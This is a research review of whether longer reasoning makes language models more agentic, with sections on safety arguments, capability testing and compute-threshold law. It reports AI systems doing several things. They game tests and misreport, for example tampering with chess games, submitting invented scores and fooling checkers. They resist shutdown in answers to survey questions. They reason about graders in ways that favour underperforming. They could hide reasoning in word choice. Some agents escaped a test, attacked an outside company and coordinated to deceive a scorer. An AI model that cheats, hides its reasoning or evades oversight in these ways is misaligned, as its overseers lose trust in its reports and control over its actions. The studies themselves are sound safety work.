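Even if an agent clearly extrapolated to projects longer than its training tasks, the result would need careful interpretation. The agent might split a 50-million-token project into 500 pieces of 100,000 tokens, each no longer than the tasks it practised in training, and every piece could be a familiar routine. It would then go beyond its training in how it chose the pieces, combined the results and responded when a piece failed.

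## Whether longer reasoning makes a model more of an agent

A model that works on a software project over 50 million tokens behaves much more like an independent worker than a chatbot does. Whether longer reasoning causes this depends on what "agentic" means, because the word covers at least four kinds of behaviour.

| Part of agency | What the model does | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|
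| Planning ahead | Chooses a step for what it makes possible later | Whether early steps change when the prompt mentions a later obstacle |
| Persistence | Keeps to its goal through setbacks and distractions | Whether it is still on task late in a long attempt |
| Acting without direction | Takes many actions on one instruction, or on none | The number of actions per instruction |
| Using means nobody asked for | Reaches the goal in a way its user did not want | The share of attempts that break a rule or fool a checker |

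These need not go together. The visitor with the map can plan every trip carefully and still wait for someone to tell him where to go next. An impatient driver might cut through a hospital's ambulance entrance without planning anything.

### Thinking without acting, and acting without much thinking

A model that spends 50,000 tokens on a proof plans ahead. It may prove a minor result early because a later step will need it, and it may persist through several failed approaches. But it does nothing outside its own text, and it stops once it has written the proof.

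*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides an example of the reverse case. It puts models in a simple tool loop with a limit of 15 minutes per task. The tasks include tracing errors through large logs and speeding up slow code. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it acts, completed 79.5% of them, and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base as R1, completed 77.8%. The reasoning model o3 completed 87.9%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could therefore do most of these tasks without long deliberation, once a harness let them use tools.

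A model can even act less when it reasons more. GPT-5.6 Luna made about four times as many calls per task with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort. But all these tests begin with an assigned task, so they measure how much a model does on one instruction, not whether it would start a project nobody had given it.

### The chess experiment

The best-known evidence that reasoning models use methods nobody asked for comes from a chess experiment. In early 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and three colleagues at Palisade Research told several models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. The models could enter commands on the computer running the game, so they could interfere with the game itself.

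OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its chess games and DeepSeek-R1 in 11%, according to Time, with hundreds of trials for each model. They were the only two that tried without a hint from the researchers; older models needed one. In one losing game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then tampered with the game. Bondarenko and his colleagues concluded that reasoning models "may resort to hacking to solve difficult problems". Xataka On quotes them in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* and notes that others soon questioned their conclusions.

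The percentages count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. The experiment also covers only one game, against an opponent these models had little chance of beating fairly, and the instruction to win left some room for a literal reading. It does show models pursuing a goal they were given by a means nobody had suggested to them.

o1-preview may have cheated when older models did not because it thinks for longer, but other differences could also explain it. Reasoning models have had training that rewards results, and many have had more practice with tools. They are also more capable, so they are better at finding a loophole and carrying out the steps to use it. A better test keeps the weights, the tools and the task the same and changes only the effort setting.

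### One model at several effort settings

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, ran this test on six models. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user would not want. For example, a sales agent short of its quota can record an invalid sale. A data-entry agent finds that the file describing one of its tasks is empty, and can make up an answer because the checker looks only at the format. An email assistant can advise its user to ignore a message that recommends a better assistant.

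More thinking could plausibly reduce cheating, if models cheat on impulse and use the time to reconsider, or increase it, if they cheat deliberately and use the time to work out how. All six models cheated more often at high effort than at low, and the differences were largest in OpenAI's models. The error bars overlapped for three of the six, so the evidence for each of those three individually is weak.

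However, every model cheated less with more effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales with longer reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. With reasoning switched off, the Claude models cheated at least as often as at any other level of effort. Both explanations may therefore be right, for different models and tasks.

As reasoning effort increased, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol looked up existing fixes rose from 15.9% to 75.0%. Part of this increase could come from taking more steps, since each step is another chance to find the fix. But on tasks Sol could solve at every effort level, the number of steps only about doubled. If the chance per step had stayed constant, doubling the steps would have raised the share to only about 29%. The rest of the increase suggests that Sol looked for shortcuts more actively, although a human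 programmer might also consult a project's history without meaning to cheat.

Even this kind of test doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning length, because developers may train a model differently for each effort level, as DeepSeek does with its length penalties. Low effort is then a separately learned way of working rather than a shortened version of high-effort reasoning.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also told the models not to use the particular exploit, and cheating fell nearly to zero in the sales setting but only modestly in the programming settings. In the data-entry setting, allowing the models to skip an impossible task reduced cheating to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still cheated 7% of the time. Much of the cheating there seems to have happened because the models believed they had to submit something. A model trying to get a high score by any means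 would have had less reason to skip the task.

### When longer reasoning loses the task

If longer reasoning made models more persistent, they should get better at keeping to a task. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes results worse. They varied how much reasoning they requested and, separately, ranked five attempts at the same question by length. They describe five ways in which results get worse.

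| What goes wrong | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details distract the model, especially Claude models | Counting two objects in a prompt padded with mathematics | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% correct to between 85% and 90% |
| The model responds to a familiar framing instead of the question, especially OpenAI's models | A trivial question worded like a famous paradox | o3 did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognize |
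| Plausible but false patterns replace sensible expectations | Predicting students' grades from their habits | Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study and more to sleep and stress |
| The model loses focus in long deductions | Logic puzzles with many linked clues | Opus 4, o3 and R1 were all less accurate in their longer attempts |
| Worrying statements become more common | Questions about being switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this less often |

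In the first four cases, the models drifted from the task. On the logic puzzles, the models moved directly from clue to clue in their shortest attempts, but in their longest they often tried every possible arrangement and doubted deductions they had already made.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose such failures, and longer reasoning did little harm on standard arithmetic tests. Some attempts may also have been long partly because the model was already confused. When a counting question contained five distractors, R1's accuracy was 70% in its shortest attempts and 30% in its longest, but there was no such drop when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves.

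The fifth case has attracted the most attention because it seems to show a model acquiring a goal of its own. In a typical question, the researchers tell the model that they have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and ask whether it is okay with that. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time, usually denying any sense of self-preservation. With the largest reasoning budget, its acceptance rate fell to 47%, and it often expressed reluctance to stop. The rate for o3 rose from 72% to 76%, while R1's stayed at about 71% to 72%.

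Gema and colleagues are cautious about this result. They chose to analyse these questions because the pattern was clear, while most of their other safety tests gave flat or noisy results. Only Sonnet 4 became consistently less accepting of being switched off as it reasoned for longer, and its responses often included doubts about whether its preference was real or simulated. The questions also prompt a model to describe its feelings, and an answer is not an attempt to avoid being switched off. Testing for persistence would require giving the model a way to stay on and checking whether the model used it.

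### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model in firm pursuit of a wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way every time. If longer reasoning makes models pursue goals more firmly, the errors they make after long reasoning should be more alike. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running each task at least 30 times and splitting a model's errors into two parts:

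$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly in 40 of 100 attempts. The first chooses the same wrong option in the remaining 60, while the second spreads its 60 mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. Under squared error, one of the measures Hägele and colleagues tried, incoherence is 40% for the first model and 60% for the second.

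Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions, whether on science questions, software tasks or questions about safety. Hard questions take longer, and this could have explained the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were clearly more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

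Requesting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to correct themselves. The effort setting therefore doesn't seem to cause incoherence, though an attempt that runs unusually long for its question is still a warning sign of it.

Neither result fits the simple view that longer reasoning makes a model pursue a hidden goal more single-mindedly. Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at long tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like a plan being carried out. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As they made the networks larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning the networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned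 to move towards it consistently.

The measure works poorly when failures are rare. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time and chooses the same wrong option the other 10%, its failures are identical. Yet the same calculation gives it an incoherence of 90%, because most of its attempts don't fail. A model that cheated in exactly the same way in one attempt out of ten would also count as mostly incoherent.

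The choice of tasks also limits the result. Hägele and colleagues used tasks where they saw no meaningful gap between what training rewards and what people want. They warn that where there is a gap, consistent error could dominate as models improve, because a better model would earn the wrong reward more reliably. One example is a task with a checker that the model can fool.

### How much depends on training

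On such tasks, training seems to matter more than thinking time. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open-weight models with versions given further reinforcement learning. The further-trained version cheated more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Across the pairs, the increase averaged 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, which fits the large share of programming and mathematics in such training.

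Greater ability explains some of the increase, since the earlier versions sometimes didn't get far enough in a task to cheat. The increase was smallest in a pair whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. That version may have picked up some of their habits by imitation.

Thaman found a larger gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero. Each task in his benchmark can be done honestly or by a shortcut. One task is to train and evaluate a small model. R1-Zero read the checking program, found that the program never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented scores. In its reasoning, R1-Zero described this as a practical response to limited time.

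| Model | Tasks completed | Used an exploit, standard tasks | Used an exploit, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

V3 and R1-Zero share their architecture and pretraining but differ in all their later training, so comparing them can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning. Thaman's design implies about 275 scored attempts per model, so V3's 0.6% is one or two incidents, and percentages that small deserve little weight. R1-Zero's 13.9% is about 38 incidents, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

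Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks and used no exploits on the standard ones, so a more capable model does not necessarily cheat more. But all 13 models that Thaman tested used exploits more often on the harder versions, where an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploits also became much more common when he linked five tasks in a chain. The agent could check its own results on the first four tasks but not on the fifth. Long projects can therefore encourage cheating by making honest work more laborious or harder to verify, even if the model thinks no longer about each step.

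Experiments that change the training give more direct evidence. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on many tasks with exploitable checkers, and the model also misbehaved in ways that went beyond the hacks it had learned on those tasks.

In July 2026, AISI published cheating rates for five models in its cybersecurity tests. It had not prompted any of them to cheat, and it regards the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese press account, reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. AISI attributes much of the behaviour to specific training techniques, including alignment training, and not to capability alone.

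In one of these runs, a configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying. Without being asked to, it eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI found no damage.

The differences were much larger in December 2026, when the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. Models from the same developer can also differ widely. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and Google's newer Gemini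 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%.

The individual figures are uncertain, and the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which could be carelessness as easily as strategy. Still, chance can't explain rates that range from under 1% to over 60% across models. All of these are reasoning models, so reasoning before acting can't by itself determine how often a model cheats. The tracker compares different models rather than effort settings, so it doesn't show how much each rate would change if the same model thought for longer.

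Other agents can also influence a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. When told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Many copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem, without access to teammates' work, 70% of those that had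 earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who uses run-time computation for more agents instead of longer reasoning may therefore get more cheating if the agents can read each other's work.

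## Which safety arguments survive the change

Much of the thinking about AI safety dates from a time when training largely determined what a model could do. Researchers reasoned about the trained network, testers examined it once, and lawmakers measured the computation used to train it. Reasoning models gain a great deal of further capability from computation at run time, after training is over.

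### Behaviour that stays near the training data

Millidge argued in 2022 that amortized systems should be more predictable than direct optimizers. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can do something entirely unlike anything it has done before, whereas an amortized system only becomes more accurate at summarizing the dataset of solutions it learned from. If that dataset contains almost nothing unsafe, a more accurate summary should be safer. The main risk is then misgeneralization, where the system gives dangerous behaviour a higher probability than the data warrant. Because researchers can measure how the accuracy of amortized systems grows with size and data, Millidge thought they could, at least in theory, characterize a system's behaviour before deployment, even for unfamiliar situations.

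The same property limits what the system can do. Some people had hoped to ask a future language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. Millidge pointed out that a model that perfectly summarized the internet of 2022 would give such a textbook almost no probability. The model would produce what people in 2022 might have imagined the textbook to say.

Reinforcement learning weakens this argument because the model now learns from its own attempts, weighted by reward. Behaviour that is rare in human text can therefore become common if a checker rewards it. DeepSeek's agents, for example, tried to obtain leaked answers during training. In the robot-sorting game experiment, a model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving every test puzzle in one family. Knowing that a model stays close to its training data is therefore of little use without also knowing which attempts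 earned rewards, and usually only the developer knows that.

Long chains of thought cause a separate problem. The model still predicts each token with a learned function, but after thousands of tokens most of its input is text it wrote itself, which may resemble nothing in its training. If a developer can predict each step of a model's work correctly 99.9% of the time, they have a 90% chance of predicting every step of a 100-step task, but only a 0.7% chance for a 5,000-step task. These figures understate how predictable final answers are, because models often recover from a wrong step and reach the same answer anyway. But if the steps are commands on a computer, each step matters as well as the final result.

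Millidge's argument is strongest for tasks of about the length and kind that a model practised. Zavidnyi and colleagues' models kept to their short routines even with 16 times the token budget, and the model that learned Twenty Questions on mammals did poorly on other animals. These failures were at least predictable from the training. A developer could extend the argument to longer tasks by testing models at the lengths and with the tools that people will use, and by publishing how much computation per task training used. If a model keeps improving with far more computation than that, its training data give little assurance about how it will behave at those higher levels.

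### Whether models aim at reward

Many early warnings assumed that reinforcement learning produces an agent whose goal is reward and who would seize control of whatever supplies it. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this misunderstands reward, which changes a network's weights during training by strengthening whatever computation led to it. The resulting system need not pursue reward or even represent it. Similarly, tips may have shaped the taxi driver's habits over twenty years without her thinking about them at every corner.

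Millidge agreed with this for systems that learn quick responses. Training does the optimizing in such systems, so they maximize reward only in the sense that a language model minimizes its prediction error. But people can also build systems that work out which action will bring the most reward, and AlphaGo Zero's tree search comes close to doing that. Millidge expected AI to develop in this direction and thought such systems posed most of the danger.

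Turner replied that direct optimization had not worked at scale. He would call a planning system reward-driven only if it was effective and most of its optimization came from the planning itself, not from learned evaluations of positions. He gave AlphaZero as a counterexample, since it still played very well without search. AlphaGo Zero is hard to classify by this test, because its network was already strong without search, but search added more than 2,000 Elo points.

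Another commenter described how a system might come to pursue reward even if no one builds a search into it. If a model finds a way to tamper with its reward during training, the tampering scores very high and training strongly reinforces it. A model that understands how its reward works could then learn to pursue reward deliberately.

Reasoning models can at least think about reward in words, and OpenAI reported in March 2026 that they do. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen that goes beyond the situation the task describes. Metagaming increased during the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its abilities, before any safety training, and more recent training runs showed the same trend. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it was probably taking such a test rose from 2% to about 21%, although its training had included no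 such tests. Metagaming also became more common where reasoning length hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Training seems to have mattered more than thinking time, as with cheating.

Turner's original claim, that reward need not become a system's goal, survives this evidence. OpenAI's findings don't show that reward became the models' goal. Metagaming accompanied good behaviour as well as bad, and the researchers expect it to be hard to tell whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

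However, we can no longer safely conclude from Turner's argument that a trained model will ignore how people grade it. A model that writes down how a grader probably works, then chooses its answer to suit the grader, is using an estimate of reward to compare its options, at least for that response. OpenAI also found that metagaming depends on incentives. Two of its tests differed only in whether a high score or a low score would prevent the model's deployment. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the test where a high score would prevent deployment, which gave the model a reason to underperform.

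A safety case that once rested on Turner's argument now needs evidence that a model behaves well even when it believes nobody is checking. Testers can gather this evidence by varying the signs of oversight in otherwise identical tasks. Training the model not to mention grading could make matters worse, because it might only learn to hide the thought. After o3's safety training, metagaming hardly changed in one test, more than doubled in another, and almost disappeared in a third, where misbehaviour also fell sharply. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model in the third test had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. In samples of real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in one to three of every 10,000 conversations or responses.

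### Hidden planning in a network of fixed depth

Millidge's doubts about hidden planners in language models were based on the fixed number of layers in a network. The argument still holds for a single token, and a narrower version holds for a whole chain of thought.

Nearly all language models are transformers. When a transformer writes a token, it can use stored results from earlier tokens, but each layer can draw only on results from the layer below. A computation that never passes through the written text therefore has to move up a layer with every step, and it ends at the top of the network. For a network with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens,

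$$\text{depth outside the text} \le L, \qquad \text{depth through the text} \le L \times T$$

A model can therefore have long sequences of dependent steps only if the intermediate results go through tokens that it writes.

This limits how much planning a model can hide, but a model can still use skills it learned in training without showing any reasoning. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues reached grandmaster strength without looking ahead because it was trained on the results of another program's searches. Similarly, a model might produce in a single pass an action that looks like the result of long scheming. The limit also applies only to steps that depend on each other, so a network can consider many alternatives in parallel as long as it does not follow any of them very far.

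Passing through the text also doesn't make a computation readable. Each token can carry up to 17 bits, so 5,000 tokens can carry up to about 85,000, and a model could in principle use its choice of words to store results that no reader would notice. The limit helps overseers only to the extent that the text means what it appears to mean.

The old conclusion no longer holds for the system as a whole, because a reasoning model has plenty of room to plan. It also seems to need that room. AISI found that the longer a task would take a person, the more tokens even the shortest successful run used. If models could do most of the work without writing it out, some of those runs should have been much shorter. This is only weak evidence about planning, since many of the tokens were commands and their results.

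In January 2025, Ryan Kidd, who helps run a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that the move to written reasoning was weakly positive for safety overall, provided that developers keep the reasoning in language. He also argued that reinforcement learning on chains of thought supervises the steps as well as the result, which would make it safer than rewarding results alone. After a reader objected, he withdrew this point and wrote that more such training would count against safety. He was right to withdraw it, since the training of models like R1 rewards the result and does not score the steps.

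The limit on hidden depth also depends on Kidd's condition. If a model reasons in internal vectors instead of tokens, its hidden computation can be *L* × *T* layers deep. An auditor can check for this by inspecting how the developer built the model, without interpreting its reasoning, so a commitment to reason only in tokens would be fairly easy to verify.

### Testing a model once before release

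Before releasing a model, developers and government institutes test whether it can do dangerous things, such as attack a computer network. They usually allow a fixed number of tokens per task and treat a low score as evidence that the model can't do the task. AISI's results on token budgets come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which compares this practice to judging a human expert under severe time pressure.

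A score at one budget is a lower bound on what the model can achieve with more. Let *s*(*C*) be the share of tasks that it solves when it may spend *C* tokens on each. A user who can afford *B* tokens is free to choose any smaller limit, so the best result available to that user is

$$S(B) = \max_{C \le B} s(C) \;\ge\; s(b) \qquad \text{for any } b \le B$$

Gema and colleagues showed that a larger budget sometimes makes results worse, but a user who notices this can go back to a smaller one. A safety test needs an upper bound on what the model can do, and an agent that fails to break into a network using 2.5 million tokens might still succeed with 50 million.

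McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 10 and 1,000 times the usual number of tokens on five benchmarks. When an agent's text became too long, the model summarized its earlier work and continued. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the system confirmed only that it had saved each answer. In the other half, it reported whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer.

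Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark, while feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and a set of software tasks. Splitting the tokens among several short attempts worked best for questions that needed no tools. A score therefore depends on the rules of the test as well as the budget. When a curve flattens, the model may have reached its limit, or it may have run out of allowed turns. Telling an agent whether it is right also gives it help it might not have in real use. This matters less for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

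In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argued that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposed that testers report performance as a curve against computation, and that they and others update benchmarks and preparedness frameworks (the rules that tie companies' test results to precautions) to allow for realistic heavy use. McFadyen and colleagues make similar recommendations and add that comparisons between generations of models should use the same rules and the same wide range of computation budgets.

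Even drawing the curve involves choices. *LLM Complexity* (2026) describes a method that uses little compute: a model writes one chain of up to 16,000 tokens, which is then cut at various points, and the model answers from the part before each cut. Because every point on the curve comes from the same chain, chance differences between attempts don't distort it. But people plan an hour's work differently from a day's, and models may also plan differently for different token limits. A chain cut off at 4,000 tokens could do worse than one written by a model told to stay within 4,000, so curves made by cutting chains are not comparable with curves made by setting limits in advance.

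Some token budgets are too expensive to test, and projecting the curve to them adds larger errors. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 50% with 10 million. If each further tenfold increase adds 10 points, it will solve 70% with a billion. But if each score comes from a separate set of 100 tasks, each has a standard error of about 5 points, and the projection has a standard error of about 18 points. The plausible range is about 35% to 100%. Using the same tasks at both budgets and testing more budgets would narrow it. Neither would show whether the curve is about to level off, since a straight line and a flattening curve can fit the same early points.

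*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence on how far such forecasts can extrapolate, though it concerns training and comes from a single benchmark. It describes forecasts of a model's success rates based on the results of models trained with less computation. These forecasts were reliable only if the largest of those models had used at least about a hundredth of the target model's training computation. For forecasts of the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, the minimum was about a thirtieth.

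If projections at run time have a similar range, they will not stay useful for long. When the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, users can afford 100 times the tested budget after two years. Testers would have to repeat their measurements at larger budgets by then, or sooner if someone releases a better harness for the model.

Pass-or-fail results are especially hard to project from small token budgets to larger ones. With fewer than 30 million tokens, every attempt at AISI's 20-hour network attack would have scored zero. Partial credit helps, and the researchers do count how many of the attack's 32 steps an agent completes. The alternative is to test at full scale, which takes a lot of computation. Five attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, could use almost 18 billion tokens for one model. One recent model used up to a billion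 tokens on a task that would take a person weeks.

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops reaching harder tasks. It still lists how to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones as an open question. Until that question is answered, evaluators should state the budget each test result covers, and safety decisions should not rely on that result for larger budgets.

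### Legal thresholds on training computation

Several laws decide which models need special scrutiny by how much computation was used to train them. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, passed in 2025. A threshold lets regulators pick out the few models that might be dangerous and leave the rest alone. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended using it only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the results would help determine what precautions it needs. They also expected regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

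In February 2025, Ord argued in an essay for Forethought that run-time computation could break this approach. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase at run time is worth as much as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining:

$$\log_{10} T_{\text{eff}} = \log_{10} T + 0.7 \log_{10} m$$

Here *T* is the computation used in training, *m* is the factor by which run-time computation increases, and *T* with the subscript "eff" is the training that would have given the same ability. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, the rule gives these multiples:

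| Training level to match | Increase needed at run time |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 27-fold |
| 10²⁶ | 720-fold |
| 10²⁷ | 19,000-fold |

Ord rounded the last figure to a 10,000-fold increase. He expected the threat to come at first from someone using a huge multiple of the usual computation on a few important tasks. He acknowledged that many techniques stopped helping long before computation had increased that much, but thought companies were quickly overcoming this. As evidence he cited o3, which made use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini. But those are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either could use the whole range.

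The research organization GovAI published a version of the same argument with a more cautious summary. Its *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* concludes that run-time scaling could "potentially undermine" rules based on training computation, whereas the Forethought essay describes it as derailing them.

Ord explains that counting run-time computation towards the threshold would not solve the problem, because the same model could then be above the line for one customer and below it for another, depending on how each used it. His tentative alternative is to keep the 10²⁶ line and add a lower one, perhaps at 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy run-time use. That would make the rules more complicated. The condition about later training might also exclude few leading models by now, since most of them are reasoning models.

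Ruiloba Portilla used the benchmark data described earlier to argue in an August 2026 reply that thresholds remain useful. In his data, models trained with more computation score higher at every token budget, and additional tokens eventually stop helping. He wrote as a fellow at MIRI, a research institute that wants an international agreement to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², so whether thresholds remain useful mattered for the institute's own proposal.

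Ruiloba Portilla estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in training takes 1.4 tenfold increases at run time, which is the inverse of Ord's 0.7. They differ over how far the exchange can continue. Gwern sided with the sceptics on this point when he wrote that search raises scores immediately but soon levels off, after which a system needs a better model to guide the search. But Ruiloba Portilla's data leave out repeated sampling and the kind of feedback that let AISI's agents keep improving up to tens of millions of tokens. The plateau is therefore a weaker defence for the kind of work that regulators worry about, such as hacking.

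Ruiloba Portilla was more concerned about a second route that Ord had described, in which developers use run-time computation to produce training data for a better model of similar size. Public data don't show whether companies repeat this cycle, but the conditions for it are in place. Models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months, relative to the size that makes the best use of a given amount of training computation. This makes them cheaper to run, so good reasoning for use as training data has become much cheaper to produce. Ord noted that computation used this way could push a model over the European threshold, but the threshold requires oversight only once the company deploys the model. Until then, a company could improve its internal models a great deal without outsiders knowing.

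Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some leading ones, fell below the American thresholds. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that relying only on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. So the thresholds began to miss capable models, as Ord had warned, but more efficient training seems to have played a larger part than he expected. Ord's argument is hard to separate from McCandlish's, because these are reasoning models, and their training is efficient partly because it teaches them to use run-time computation well.

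backslashN saw bad news here for international agreements too. One proposal would allow developers to publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If 10²⁶ operations or fewer are enough for a leading model, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough as well.

As of October 2026, the threshold was 10²⁵ in Europe and 10²⁶ in California and New York, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other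 companies because he believes it trains more efficiently.

A lower threshold also covers more models. When a federal bill drafted by Anthropic with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations was circulating in October, the investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Kumar and Manning estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, which gives his worry some support. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would exempt more of the efficient models that McCandlish described, so no single threshold can keep the list short and include every capable model. Limiting the rule to large developers,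 as Anthropic recommends, addresses part of Sacks's objection but exempts a small company that trains a dangerous model.

The alternative is to measure what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches a model to reason at length. Tests of the finished model reflect that training if testers allow enough run-time computation. A training threshold can still help decide which models to test, but falling below it is no longer good evidence that a model is harmless.

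### How many copies can run at first

Expensive run-time computation also has a safety advantage. One older worry was that a company finishing the first human-level AI could use its training hardware to run a vast number of copies at once, by one estimate several hundred million for about a year each. Kidd thought this much less likely if the first such systems are as expensive to run as o3, which at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on a reasoning benchmark. He guessed that running leading models would cost about 1,000 times more than people had expected.

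Ord made the same point in his essay for Forethought. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, a fixed number of chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. A company that could otherwise have run 5 million copies of a system could run only 50,000. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers could then study them, and governments could see what they do, before the systems transformed the economy. Anyone who stole such a model would have to pay just as much to run it.

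Gwern objected that companies need not release their most expensive models. They can use these models internally to produce training data until a better model costs no more to run than the old one did. The high cost then delays the release, and outsiders first get access to the system when it is already cheap enough to run in many copies.

Falling prices suggest that the limit on copies is real but won't last long. Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely, so the table shows how long they would take to offset an extra run-time cost at three rates. The fastest is Ruiloba Portilla's median, a 73-fold fall per year.

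| Extra cost at run time | Prices fall 5-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 73-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
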